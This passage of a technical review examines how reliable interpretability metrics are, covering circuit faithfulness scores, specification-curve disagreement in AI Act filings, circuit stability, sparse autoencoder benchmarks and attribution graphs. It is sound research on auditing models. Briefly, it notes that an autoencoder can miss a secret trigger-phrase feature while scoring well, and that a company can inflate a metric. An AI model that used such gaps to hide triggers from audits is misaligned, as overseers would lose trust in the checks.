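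Miller and colleagues concluded that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone specifies the replacement. For the indirect object task, zeros are appropriate if the circuit should include whatever the model uses to determine that a name comes next, while averages are appropriate if it should cover only the choice between the names. As Shanklin and colleagues argued about attributions, two scores can disagree because they measure different things.

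Some results depend less on the replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a method for finding the backup heads in this circuit. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its ranking scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with zeros, averages, resampling and random noise as replacements. Ranking heads by removing them one at a time scored between 0.603 and 0.753. A method that accounts for backups may therefore be more stable as well as more accurate, at least on this task.

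Researchers already use informal pass marks despite these problems. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the performance difference between an original and an altered run, with no upper limit. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, where 1 would match the model. Such a circuit would easily pass an 85% test while behaving very differently from the model it is supposed to explain.

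### Two circuits of the same size

A score that changes with the procedure could still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing circuits of equal size, so that no circuit could score higher just by keeping more of the model.

They used 14 tasks, four of which come from published circuit studies of ordinary trained models: the indirect object task, Greater-Than (completing a year so that it is later than a given year), completing the documentation of a Python function, and predicting the letters of an acronym. The other ten come from InterpBench, a benchmark of small models with known circuits.

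Each circuit received two scores. The first was *validation faithfulness*, measured on 100 prompts:

*V*(*C*) = − average KL divergence between the model's output probabilities and the circuit's

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical, so a higher *V* is better. Geng and colleagues calculated *V* with each of the three replacements.

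The other score was *held-out behaviour*, measured on 100 different prompts:

*Q*(*C*) = average share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the intact model

For Greater-Than, *Q* was instead the share of valid completions. They always measured *Q* with resampling, using three replacement prompts for each test prompt. If *B* is the circuit with better held-out behaviour and *W* the worse one, the faithfulness score *misranks* the pair when

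*Q*(*B*) > *Q*(*W*) but *V*(*W*) > *V*(*B*).

Geng and colleagues first made circuits without using a search method. They took each known circuit, replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of its components with others from outside it, and compared the resulting circuits with each other. With resampling, *V* misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs on the four ordinary tasks. On Greater-Than, the rate was 4.4% with resampling, 6.2% with averages and 53.4% with zeros. The score with zeros was no better than random ranking, which would get about half the pairs wrong. The mistakes were also large. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the better score had a *Q* 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

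No replacement was safest everywhere. On the indirect object task, the rates were 6.1% with resampling, 24.7% with averages and 19.5% with zeros.

They then ran four automatic search methods 30 times on each task. ACDC removes connections one by one if the output barely changes. EAP and EAP-IG use gradients to estimate the effect of each connection, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. Geng and colleagues compared only circuits from the same method and task. On the four ordinary tasks, the score misranked these shares of pairs:

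| Search method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Rates with resampling were lower for three of the four methods on the InterpBench models, and ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%. Changing the formula did not help much. On the ordinary tasks with resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs overall, compared with 16.4% for a score based on logit differences and 17.6% for one based on probability differences. Requiring all three scores to agree would not remove the problem, because all three ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons.

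A better search method cannot fix this by itself. Even if the search finds the better circuit, a researcher who uses the score to choose between candidates may discard it.

### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute this to *context distortion*. During the test, the circuit's components still run, but some of their inputs no longer come from the original sentence. When the model processes a sentence about Mary and John, a name-mover head normally receives signals that all derive from that sentence. In a resampling test, it may receive some signals about Mary and John and others about Gary, Nora and Naomi. Each signal is natural in its own sentence, but the combination may never occur in ordinary use. So the circuit that performs best on such mixtures may not be the one that best reproduces the model's behaviour.

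To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the automatic searches. Each pair had to be misranked in the same way on both the validation and the held-out prompts, and the difference in *Q* had to be at least half a percentage point. Without changing the circuits, they then put back some of the signals that the intact model had produced for the same prompt. For each pair they tried up to 50 sets of connections, from about 80% of the eligible groups down to about 5%. A case counted as reversed if restoring a set corrected the ranking on the validation prompts and again on the held-out prompts.

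This reversed 96 of the 100 cases. In 60 cases, about 5% of the groups were enough, and these typically restored the inputs to a single component. The ranking of two circuits can therefore depend on a few signals that are in neither circuit.

### An ablation test as the yardstick

These results are less damaging for resampling than the headline figures suggest. The median misranked pair from the automatic searches differed by only 0.67 percentage points in *Q*. On a task with one answer per prompt, 100 prompts with three replacements each give 300 answers, so 0.67 points is a difference of two answers, and another set of test prompts could easily reverse the order. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed by five points or more, so the score rarely led to a much worse choice, though it often could not separate two nearly equal circuits.

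Part of the disagreement may also arise because one measure compares probabilities and the other compares answers. Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" 51% and "John" 49%. A circuit that swaps these probabilities has an almost perfect KL score but the wrong answer, while one that gives "Mary" 99% and "John" 1% has the right answer but a much worse KL score. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures need not agree. With resampling, *V* and *Q* also use the same kind of replacement, so context distortion affects both and cannot fully explain their disagreement.

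The figures for zero ablation involve much larger losses, but they depend on using *Q* as the measure. *Q* is itself an ablation test that uses resampling, so it agrees better with a faithfulness score that also uses resampling. Miller and colleagues would say that zero ablation tests for a larger mechanism, including the parts that stay the same from prompt to prompt. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that the two procedures rank circuits very differently, but it doesn't show that zero ablation is wrong unless we assume that resampling is right.

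Geng and colleagues defend *Q* by noting that the ten InterpBench circuits score at least 97%, the published indirect object circuit scores 99%, and circuits generally score lower as more of their original components are replaced. This is reasonable support, but the published circuit for Python documentation scores only 34%. Either that circuit is poor or *Q* is unsuitable for it, and we cannot tell which from the score alone.

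*Q* also measures behaviour rather than mechanism, as Geng and colleagues state. In the example of two identical sub-circuits, a circuit with only one of them would get a perfect *Q* and a perfect *V*. The "better" circuit in each pair reproduces more of the model's answers, but it could still do so through a different mechanism.

The restoration experiment lacked a control. Geng and colleagues chose pairs that were already misranked, allowed up to 50 attempts at each, and did not compare the restored signals with matched random changes. If two circuits are nearly equal, many small changes might reverse their order. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs and counting how many became misranked would show whether the intact signals improve the ranking or merely disturb it. Without that test, the 96 reversals are good evidence that rankings depend on context, but weaker evidence that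 distortion caused the original mistakes.

The evidence gives a certifier more reason to distrust rankings based on differences of one or two points, which mean little, than to distrust every circuit score. A large difference between circuits is more informative, but only if the certifier has specified what the circuit is supposed to explain and chosen the replacement to match.

### Scores that remove the circuit instead

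Geng and colleagues do not propose restoration as a new score, because the restored signals may supply information the circuit could not compute on its own. They leave open how to isolate a circuit without distorting its context.

One alternative is to remove the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, define a score called *kill*:

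kill = [ *F*(*M*) − *F*(*M* without *C*) ] ÷ [ *F*(*M*) − *F*(nothing) ]

Here *F*(nothing) is the result when the researcher replaces the signals of every candidate head. A kill of 1 means that removing the circuit does as much damage as removing every candidate head, so kill is another form of the weaker completeness test. For a small circuit, measuring kill involves replacing far fewer signals than the usual faithfulness test does, so it should distort less of the context.

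A high kill score could also come from heads that the model uses for everything. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore remove the same circuit while the model performs other tasks, and subtract the average damage on those tasks from the kill score. The result, which they call *net*, distinguishes a circuit for choosing names from a set of heads that the model needs for almost everything.

Backup heads remain a problem for any score based on removal. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored each group in the indirect object circuit on its own, the backup name movers had an effect of 0.74 and the primary name movers only 0.14, because the backups compensate when the primary heads are missing. Their search method corrects for this by sometimes holding other heads at their original values, which prevents those heads from compensating. With this correction, the primary heads scored 1.16 and the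 backups 0.60. Their kill score does not include the correction, so it can still underrate a circuit that has a backup elsewhere in the model.

They also criticise how researchers combine faithfulness scores for circuits of different sizes. One common summary, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, so circuits that overshoot the model score higher. Another, the circuit-model distance (CMD), penalises deviations in both directions. Both give a circuit with 1% of the components no more weight than one with 50%, although almost any method can recover the behaviour with half of the model, so their own summary gives small circuits more weight. Their search method does well on the new scores, partly as expected because the same team designed both, but it also beat a leading rival on CMD.

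The other common response is to report several scores. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a software toolkit from the company Lexsi Labs, provides six checks instead of a single faithfulness score, because changing the replacement values can reverse the ranking of search methods. Having six checks makes it harder for a researcher to report only the most flattering number. A standard that required all six would still have to specify the replacement values for each one.

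## Two analysts, one model: a test of whether circuit findings repeat

Two competent analysts can study the same model with the same software and still choose different replacement values, metrics and thresholds. If those choices lead them to different conclusions, a regulator cannot rely on either one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often this kind of disagreement would occur on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. It compared the statements analysts would put in the technical file the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

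### 15,840 ways to run one analysis

Mahale ran the software under every combination of seven choices instead of recruiting analysts. The study treated each combination, called a *specification*, as one defensible way of working, and every option came from a published implementation. The design comes from psychology, where researchers use it to check whether a finding depends on choices another team could reasonably have made differently.

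| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective that guides the search for a circuit | 7 |
| Method of replacing signals outside the circuit | 7 |
| Kind of altered prompt that supplies the replacement values | 4 |
| Metric that scores the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold that determines the circuit's size | 3 |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the sample of prompts | 5 |

Two of the replacement methods do not use altered prompts, so the second and third choices combine in 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 ways. With the other choices, that makes 18,480 specifications. One of the seven search objectives crashed every time because of an error in the software library, which Miller and colleagues had released with their study of faithfulness scores. Mahale left the error in place because the library was part of what was being tested. The other six objectives gave 15,840 specifications.

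Mahale preregistered the study, fixing the analysis plan before the main run, and drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome.

A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement for the file, without using a language model. The main version, for the people who oversee the system, names the dominant part of the model (early, middle or late layers) and describes the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed, depending on how many components it involves. Another version, for people affected by a decision, starts with the part of the input that mattered. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 specifications, so only the other 7,561 produced a statement.

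### The flip rate and the filing criterion

Let *N* be the number of specifications that produced a statement, and *n*ᶜ the number that produced statement *c*. The *flip rate* is the chance that two specifications picked at random give different statements:

flip rate = 1 − [ sum over all statements of *n*ᶜ(*n*ᶜ − 1) ] ÷ [ *N*(*N* − 1) ]

The *modal share* is the proportion that gives the most common statement:

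modal share = largest *n*ᶜ ÷ *N*

Under Mahale's filing criterion, a provider may file the most common statement if

modal share ≥ 1 − *α*,

where *α* is the proportion of dissent that the regulator will tolerate.

Suppose ten analysts study a model. Seven attribute a behaviour to the early layers, two to the late layers and one to the middle layers. The modal share is 70%, so the early-layer statement passes if the regulator tolerates 30% dissent but fails if it tolerates only 20%. Of the 45 pairs of analysts, 21 agree on the early layers and one agrees on the late layers. The other 23 pairs disagree, which is a flip rate of 51%. About half of all pairs can therefore disagree even when a clear majority of analysts supports one statement. At a modal share of 80%, about a third of pairs would still disagree.

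### What the study found

The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to a distributed circuit in the early layers. It covered 41.1% of the specifications, so it failed at all three tolerances Mahale had set in advance, which required 95%, 90% and 80%. The next most common statement, with 28.5%, attributed the behaviour to a sparse circuit in the late layers.

Vaguer statements failed too. The simplest one for an affected person had only two versions, and the more common version covered 72.9%. The result also did not depend much on where Mahale set the boundaries between sparse, moderate and distributed circuits. Halving or doubling all of them kept the flip rate between 72% and 75%.

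Mahale then calculated how much disagreement would remain if a standard fixed one choice and left the other six open.

| Choice fixed by the standard | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Replacement method | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Kind of altered prompt | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

The choice of metric has the largest effect on the statements but hardly affects the size of the circuits. It explained 0.7% of the variation in size, while the combination of replacement method and altered prompt explained 78.8%. A committee that looked only at the circuits would probably standardise the replacement method and leave the flip rate at about 70%.

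A standard that fixed all seven choices would make the analysts agree, because they would be running the same program on the same prompts. The committee would still need a reason to believe those settings give the right answer.

### How much of the disagreement comes from size

The selected circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges (connections between components), out of 32,491 in the model. Every circuit with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same early-layer claim, and these circuits account for most of the early-layer claims. The second most common claim, about late layers, describes small circuits. The two claims therefore contradict each other partly because one analyst reports a handful of connections while another reports almost a third of those in the model.

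To remove this effect, Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and reduced the statement to the layers alone. The flip rate fell to 27.1%, still above the 20% that Mahale had set in advance as the threshold for instability. Fixing the size reduced disagreement more than fixing any of the seven choices. But the 27.1% averages over very different cases. With the standard statement, 34% to 58% of same-size pairs disagreed at each size from 10 to 2,000 edges, and none disagreed at 5,000 edges or more. The benefit of fixing the size in a standard would therefore depend on the size chosen.

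Circuits from the search methods were more consistent than random circuits of the same size. With size fixed, their flip rate on the standard statement was 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. Their edges also overlapped more than chance would predict, but the median pair shared only 4% of the edges that appeared in either circuit, and only 1% of pairs shared more than 80%.

The random circuits also expose a weakness in the filing criterion. Random circuits with 1,000 edges or more all gave the same statement, because that many random edges touch every component in the model. A company that declared only settings that lead to 10,000-edge circuits would get a modal share of 100%, and so would a company that picked that many edges at random. Under Mahale's protocol, the filer declares the range of settings, with a citation for each, and the rule that produces the statement. A regulator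 would do better to set the range and the rule itself, and to require that the circuits beat random ones of the same size.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale preregistered a repeat on another small model, Pythia-160m, but had not yet run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

The threshold eliminated more than half the specifications, and it also did so unevenly. It removed 0.3% of those scored by comprehensiveness, 63.0% of those scored by KL divergence, 67.9% by logit difference and 77.9% by sufficiency. Comprehensiveness ended up supplying 52% of the results instead of the intended 25%. The headline figures therefore give most weight to a metric that Hsia and colleagues had shown a company can inflate without changing its model's predictions.

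Mahale counts a setting as defensible if a published implementation includes it, and gives all such settings equal weight. Working analysts would be more selective. A third of the statements came from circuits with only 10 edges, which gave the right answer on only about half of the examples. An analyst who checked would probably discard those circuits. The 73.2% is best read as the disagreement the software permits, which may be well above the disagreement between experienced analysts.

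We would need a study with real analysts to learn which settings people actually choose when they look for circuits and how often their conclusions conflict. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an influential neuroscience study of this kind, in which research groups analysed the same brain-imaging data to answer the same question and got different results.

### A circuit as a statistical estimate

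Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, much like the result of an opinion poll. Let *S*(*e*, *x*, *x*′) be the change in the model's output on prompt *x* when edge *e* carries the signal it would carry on an altered prompt *x*′. The researcher wants to know the edge's average effect over the whole task:

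*μ*ₑ = average of *S*(*e*, *x*, *x*′) over all the prompts the task could include

The researcher averages each edge's estimated effect over a sample of prompts and keeps the edges with the largest averages. On GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often close to half the mean. When effects were estimated with EAP, the fast gradient method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Small errors in the averages can change which edges are kept. If the cut-off is 0.100, an edge with an estimated effect of 0.101 is in the circuit, but it would be dropped if a new sample gave an estimate of 0.099.

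Méloux and colleagues measured how consistently a search finds the same circuit by redrawing the prompts 100 times from the original set, with replacement, and repeating the search each time. Across three models and three tasks, the circuits overlapped by 56% on average. Changing the method could reduce the overlap further. On the Greater-Than task in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, one combination of published settings produced a circuit that overlapped by only 9% with the median circuit. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 80% over at least 100 redraws.

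Better methods can reduce some of this variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* introduces a scoring method called CEAP. Circuits found with different prompts overlapped at least as much under CEAP as under EAP-IG, and often more. Other variation comes from the model itself. In the same paper's tests of how GPT-2 small matches verbs to subjects, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges, so an average over both groups would not describe how the model handles either.

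### When the evidence fits several explanations

More data cannot settle a question if two explanations fit all of it equally well. Statisticians call this *non-identifiability*. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets it out formally for interpretability. The researcher chooses which questions *q* to ask about the model, which explanations *e* to allow, and a measure *D* of the distance between two answers. The error of an explanation is

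*L*(*e*) = average over the questions of *D*( the model's actual answer to *q*, the answer *e* predicts )

The problem is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error.

If the only test is whether a circuit reproduces the output, the model with two identical sub-circuits from the previous section fails this condition. The two are the same size, so a preference for small circuits cannot decide between them, and neither can another million prompts. Wang and colleagues' completeness test helps because it checks something other than whether the circuit reproduces the output, and using fewer kinds of test can never reduce the number of tied explanations.

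Real networks have this problem too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an exhaustive search of small networks trained on Boolean functions, which combine true and false inputs. The search found several circuits with zero error in the same network, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

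Méloux and colleagues caution that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it, since noise and crude approximations also make circuits unstable. Mahale's flip rate mixes these causes, and the study was not designed to separate them.

### Could the different circuits be equivalent?

If several circuits describe one mechanism equally well, disagreement between analysts may be less serious than it appears. Bayat Makou and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using a task in which the model copies a word from earlier in the text. They varied only how common the words were. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three repeats of a search, yet a circuit from one repeat worked just as well on the test prompts of another. In every model but the smallest, the edges common to most word-frequency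 groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to follow two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. The parts specific to one rule's circuit did not help with the other rule.

Mahale responds to this objection with a measurement. Pairs of circuits in the study agreed 60.3% of the time on whether an example came out right or wrong. Two circuits that are each right fairly often will agree on many examples by luck, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

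kappa = ( observed agreement − chance agreement ) ÷ ( 1 − chance agreement )

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.015, and Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because kappa can also be close to zero for two good circuits that make occasional unrelated mistakes. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of examples, exactly the rate expected by chance. The circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied seem to fit this description. In the four larger models, their average accuracy was between 88% and 96%, which implies chance agreement of about 79% to 92%. The observed agreement was 78% to 93%, so kappa would be near zero there too, even though the other tests suggest a shared mechanism.

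Mahale's argument is stronger for the smallest circuits. GPT-2 small almost always prefers the right name on this task, so a circuit that is right half the time cannot be an equivalent description of the model's behavior. For larger circuits, the objection remains unresolved. A transfer test like the one on the Pythia models would be more informative than kappa, because it would check whether the edges common to most specifications can do the task.

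Even if the circuits were equivalent, the statements would not be safe to file. An official who reads that a behaviour depends on the early layers may ask the company to monitor those layers. If a late-layer circuit fits the evidence equally well, the file should disclose that. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit, and Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

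Prescribing the settings would make circuits more repeatable, but not necessarily better. Seth and colleagues ran one search method with fixed settings on twelve combinations of model and task, and the selected components overlapped by 80–92% across three random seeds. All twelve circuits scored at least 0.91 on a test that patches signals. On a harsher test that sets everything outside the circuit to zero, scores ranged from 0.24 for a Gemma model to 1.00 for Phi-2, both on the indirect object task.

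## Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs: how completeness is scored

The circuits in the previous two sections consist of parts the model already has, such as attention heads and the connections between them. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers must first construct the parts, called features, and anything the features fail to capture is lost before the search for a circuit begins. Researchers therefore score how much of the model's signal the features preserve, but these scores can be high even when the autoencoder has found few of the patterns that matter.

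### What the reconstruction scores count

In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the signal *h* that passes between layers is a list of 2,304 numbers. A dictionary for it may hold tens of thousands of patterns, of which the autoencoder uses perhaps a hundred at a time to build its approximation *ĥ* = *Dz*. Three common scores need only the signals:

reconstruction error = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

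explained variance = 1 − [ average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² ] ÷ [ average of ‖*h* − mean of *h*‖² ]

sparsity (L0) = average number of non-zero entries in *z*

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, so the first score is a squared distance. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the mean. It gives the most weight to the parts of the signal that vary most. If a signal has two independent parts with variances of 95 and 5, an autoencoder that reproduces only the first explains 95% of the variance, even if the model's output depends entirely on the second.

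A fourth score, *loss recovered*, takes account of what the model does with the signal. The researcher puts *ĥ* in place of *h*, lets the model continue, and measures how well it predicts the next token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define the score as

loss recovered = ( *H*ᵣ − *H*₀ ) ÷ ( *H* − *H*₀ )

where *H* is the model's ordinary prediction loss, *H*ᵣ its loss with the reconstruction, and *H*₀ its loss when zeros replace the signal. The loss for a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so lower is better.

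Suppose the ordinary loss is 3, the loss with the reconstruction is 3.5, and the loss with zeros is 13. Loss recovered is (3.5 − 13) ÷ (3 − 13), or 95%. The missing 5% is half a unit of loss, which means the model typically gives the correct token about 39% less probability than it would without the reconstruction. The score is high mainly because using zeros raises the loss so much. If the researcher used average signals as the baseline instead, and these raised the loss only to 5, the same autoencoder would recover 75%.

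Averaging over tokens also hides rare failures. If a feature matters on one token in 10,000, and losing it raises the loss on that token by 10, the average loss rises by 0.001 and loss recovered falls by 0.01 percentage points. An autoencoder could therefore miss the feature that makes a model respond to a secret trigger phrase and still score 95%.

Researchers usually plot reconstruction against sparsity, because using more features at once makes reconstruction easier. Even a perfect result on both would not show that the dictionary explains anything. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every signal with a single feature by having a separate entry for each signal.

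### SAEBench and its audit

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to test autoencoders on more than reconstruction. It has eight metrics:

| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well with the reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a text label predicts when a feature is active |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features can identify a known concept, such as the sentiment of a review |
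| Feature absorption | Whether a general feature has odd gaps, such as a "starts with S" feature that ignores some S words |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing certain features removes hazardous biology knowledge and little else |
| RAVEL | Whether editing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while Parisians still speak French |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
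| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the features for one category leaves the detection of others intact |

SAEBench trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and found that better reconstruction did not reliably improve results on other metrics. "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which nest small dictionaries of general features inside larger ones, reconstructed signals slightly worse than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity. Larger dictionaries raised loss recovered and label scores in every design but worsened feature absorption. Someone who chose an autoencoder by loss recovered alone could easily pick one that separates concepts badly.

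In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin, who had helped to build SAEBench, audited its general quality metrics and concluded that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP. TPP scores fell as training went on. On artificial signals with known features, SCR ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. SCR and TPP are two of the five metrics on which the Matryoshka design had done best, so the evidence for that design is weaker than it first appeared. The evidence against relying on reconstruction is less affected, because it also comes from absorption and RAVEL.

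Sparse probing scores tracked how well autoencoders recovered the true features of the artificial signals, but they could not distinguish good autoencoders from mediocre ones. When probes tested for single features using up to 16 autoencoder features each, almost every trained autoencoder scored above 99%, even though their dictionaries' match to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect.

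Chanin also compared four closely related autoencoders on real signals, training each from three random seeds. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the four, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The field's most repeatable scores are therefore largely reconstruction scores, whose validity is in doubt.

### Scoring the labels

A dictionary has too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers have language models write the labels and test them. In a typical test, a second model reads the label and new passages, then predicts which passages activate the feature. The label's score is the share of correct predictions.

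A wrong label can pass this test. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper that introduced attribution graphs, gives an example from its own research. The researchers concluded from example passages that one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually represented the addition of a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The wrong label would probably score well, because such sums always end in 5. Only a sum that reaches 5 with other final digits, such as 7 + 8, distinguishes the two labels, and a random sample of passages would rarely contain one.

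The mix of test passages can also inflate a label's score. In one common version of the test, half of the passages activate the feature. Suppose a label lets the second model correctly classify 90% of the active passages and 90% of the inactive ones, and the feature is active in one ordinary passage in 1,000. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, the model would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 9,990. A label that scores 90% on the test could therefore be nearly useless for finding the feature in ordinary text.

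Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the randomisation check that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps. They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. In many settings, the trained and random models had similar label scores and similar reconstruction scores, particularly among the larger models. As a control, they gave a trained model a fresh random signal for every token. Label scores then fell almost to chance, which shows that the scoring method can produce low scores.

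The labels for a random network may still be accurate. Such a network passes on information about which word it received, so a feature can respond to one word and be labeled correctly. Heap and colleagues found that features in trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while those in random models did not. The label score does not measure this difference or test whether the model uses the feature.

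### Known features and random directions

Artificial data offers the most direct test of whether an autoencoder that reconstructs its input well has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and built each signal from about 20 of them. Some features appeared far more often than others, as real features seem to. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of which were among the most frequent.

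Designs with the same explained variance can therefore recover features at very different rates. The setup was simple, with features that occurred independently, and the designs might perform differently on real signals. But explained variance alone is not enough to tell whether the recovery rate is high or low.

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders, on real models, with versions whose features had to stay random or nearly random. In the main version, "soft-frozen", each feature's direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) In the "frozen decoder" version, the directions could not change.

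| | Ordinary | Soft-frozen | Frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Label score | 0.90 | about 0.87 | not compared here |
| RAVEL | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics cannot certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. The soft-frozen results support this less strongly than they seem to, because a limit of 0.8 leaves a lot of room to learn. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any given true feature. If it moves towards that feature as far as the limit allows, the similarity rises to about 0.6. A soft-frozen dictionary may therefore contain substantial learned structure. The fully frozen version is a cleaner test, and it did clearly worse on reconstruction and RAVEL. But on sparse probing it matched the ordinary autoencoder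 at one level of sparsity, where both scored 0.70. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will line up with a concept by chance.

Training the same autoencoder twice on the same data can also produce different concepts (*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). Chanin cites a study in which only about 30% of features recurred across random seeds. Explained variance does not detect this because it depends only on the final approximation *ĥ*, not on the features that make it up.

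### AxBench: autoencoders against simple methods

An autoencoder might still be the best available tool for a practical job. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested two such jobs on two Gemma models: detecting a concept in a text, and steering a model to include the concept in its answers. For each model and layer tested, 500 concepts came from published labels of autoencoder features, and another language model wrote examples with and without each concept.

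One simple alternative to autoencoders, *difference in means*, averages the model's activations over texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average over texts that do not. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Difference in means scored 0.942 and autoencoders scored 0.695.

For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score combines them so that one poor rating lowers it sharply. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, difference in means 0.239 and autoencoders 0.165.

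Poor labels explain much of the gap in detection. When Wu and colleagues used examples instead of the published labels to pick the best feature for each concept, the autoencoders' detection score rose to 0.917, close to the 0.914 of a method that only counts words. Steering did not improve, so the feature that best detects a concept may not be the one that best produces it.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) defends autoencoders on this benchmark. Its method uses labelled data to choose and name the features, and it brought steering close to the level of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that needs little compute. This shows that the original test underrated the features. But LoRA scored only 0.615 in the original comparison, well below prompting.

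The rival methods all need someone to name the concept in advance. An autoencoder can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, and AxBench does not test that. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found some incorrect labels, but also notes that an autoencoder can split a classifier's decision into several separate features, where an ordinary classifier finds only the most relevant one.

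### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

An attribution graph traces how a model's features produced a particular output from a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build one by first replacing the model's MLP layers with a *transcoder*, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input. In their *cross-layer* version, a feature in one layer can contribute directly to the output of every later layer.

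The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. When it replaced all the MLP layers at once, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. Excluding the easiest tokens from the test lowered this figure, and small errors can also build up from layer to layer.

For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever the transcoder missed. Each missing piece becomes an *error node*, which influences later nodes but has no inputs and no interpretation, so an analyst tracing a path backwards has to stop there. With the error nodes added and the attention patterns fixed, the substitute model gives exactly the same output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that this match holds only for that prompt. Because the match is guaranteed, it is not evidence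 of a good explanation. The quality of the explanation depends on how much the error nodes contribute to the output.

Two scores measure this. Ameisen and colleagues drop the plus and minus signs from the connections and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. For each node, let *e* be the share of its input that comes from error nodes, and *w* its total influence on the output. Then

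completeness = [ sum of *w*(1 − *e*) ] ÷ [ sum of *w* ]

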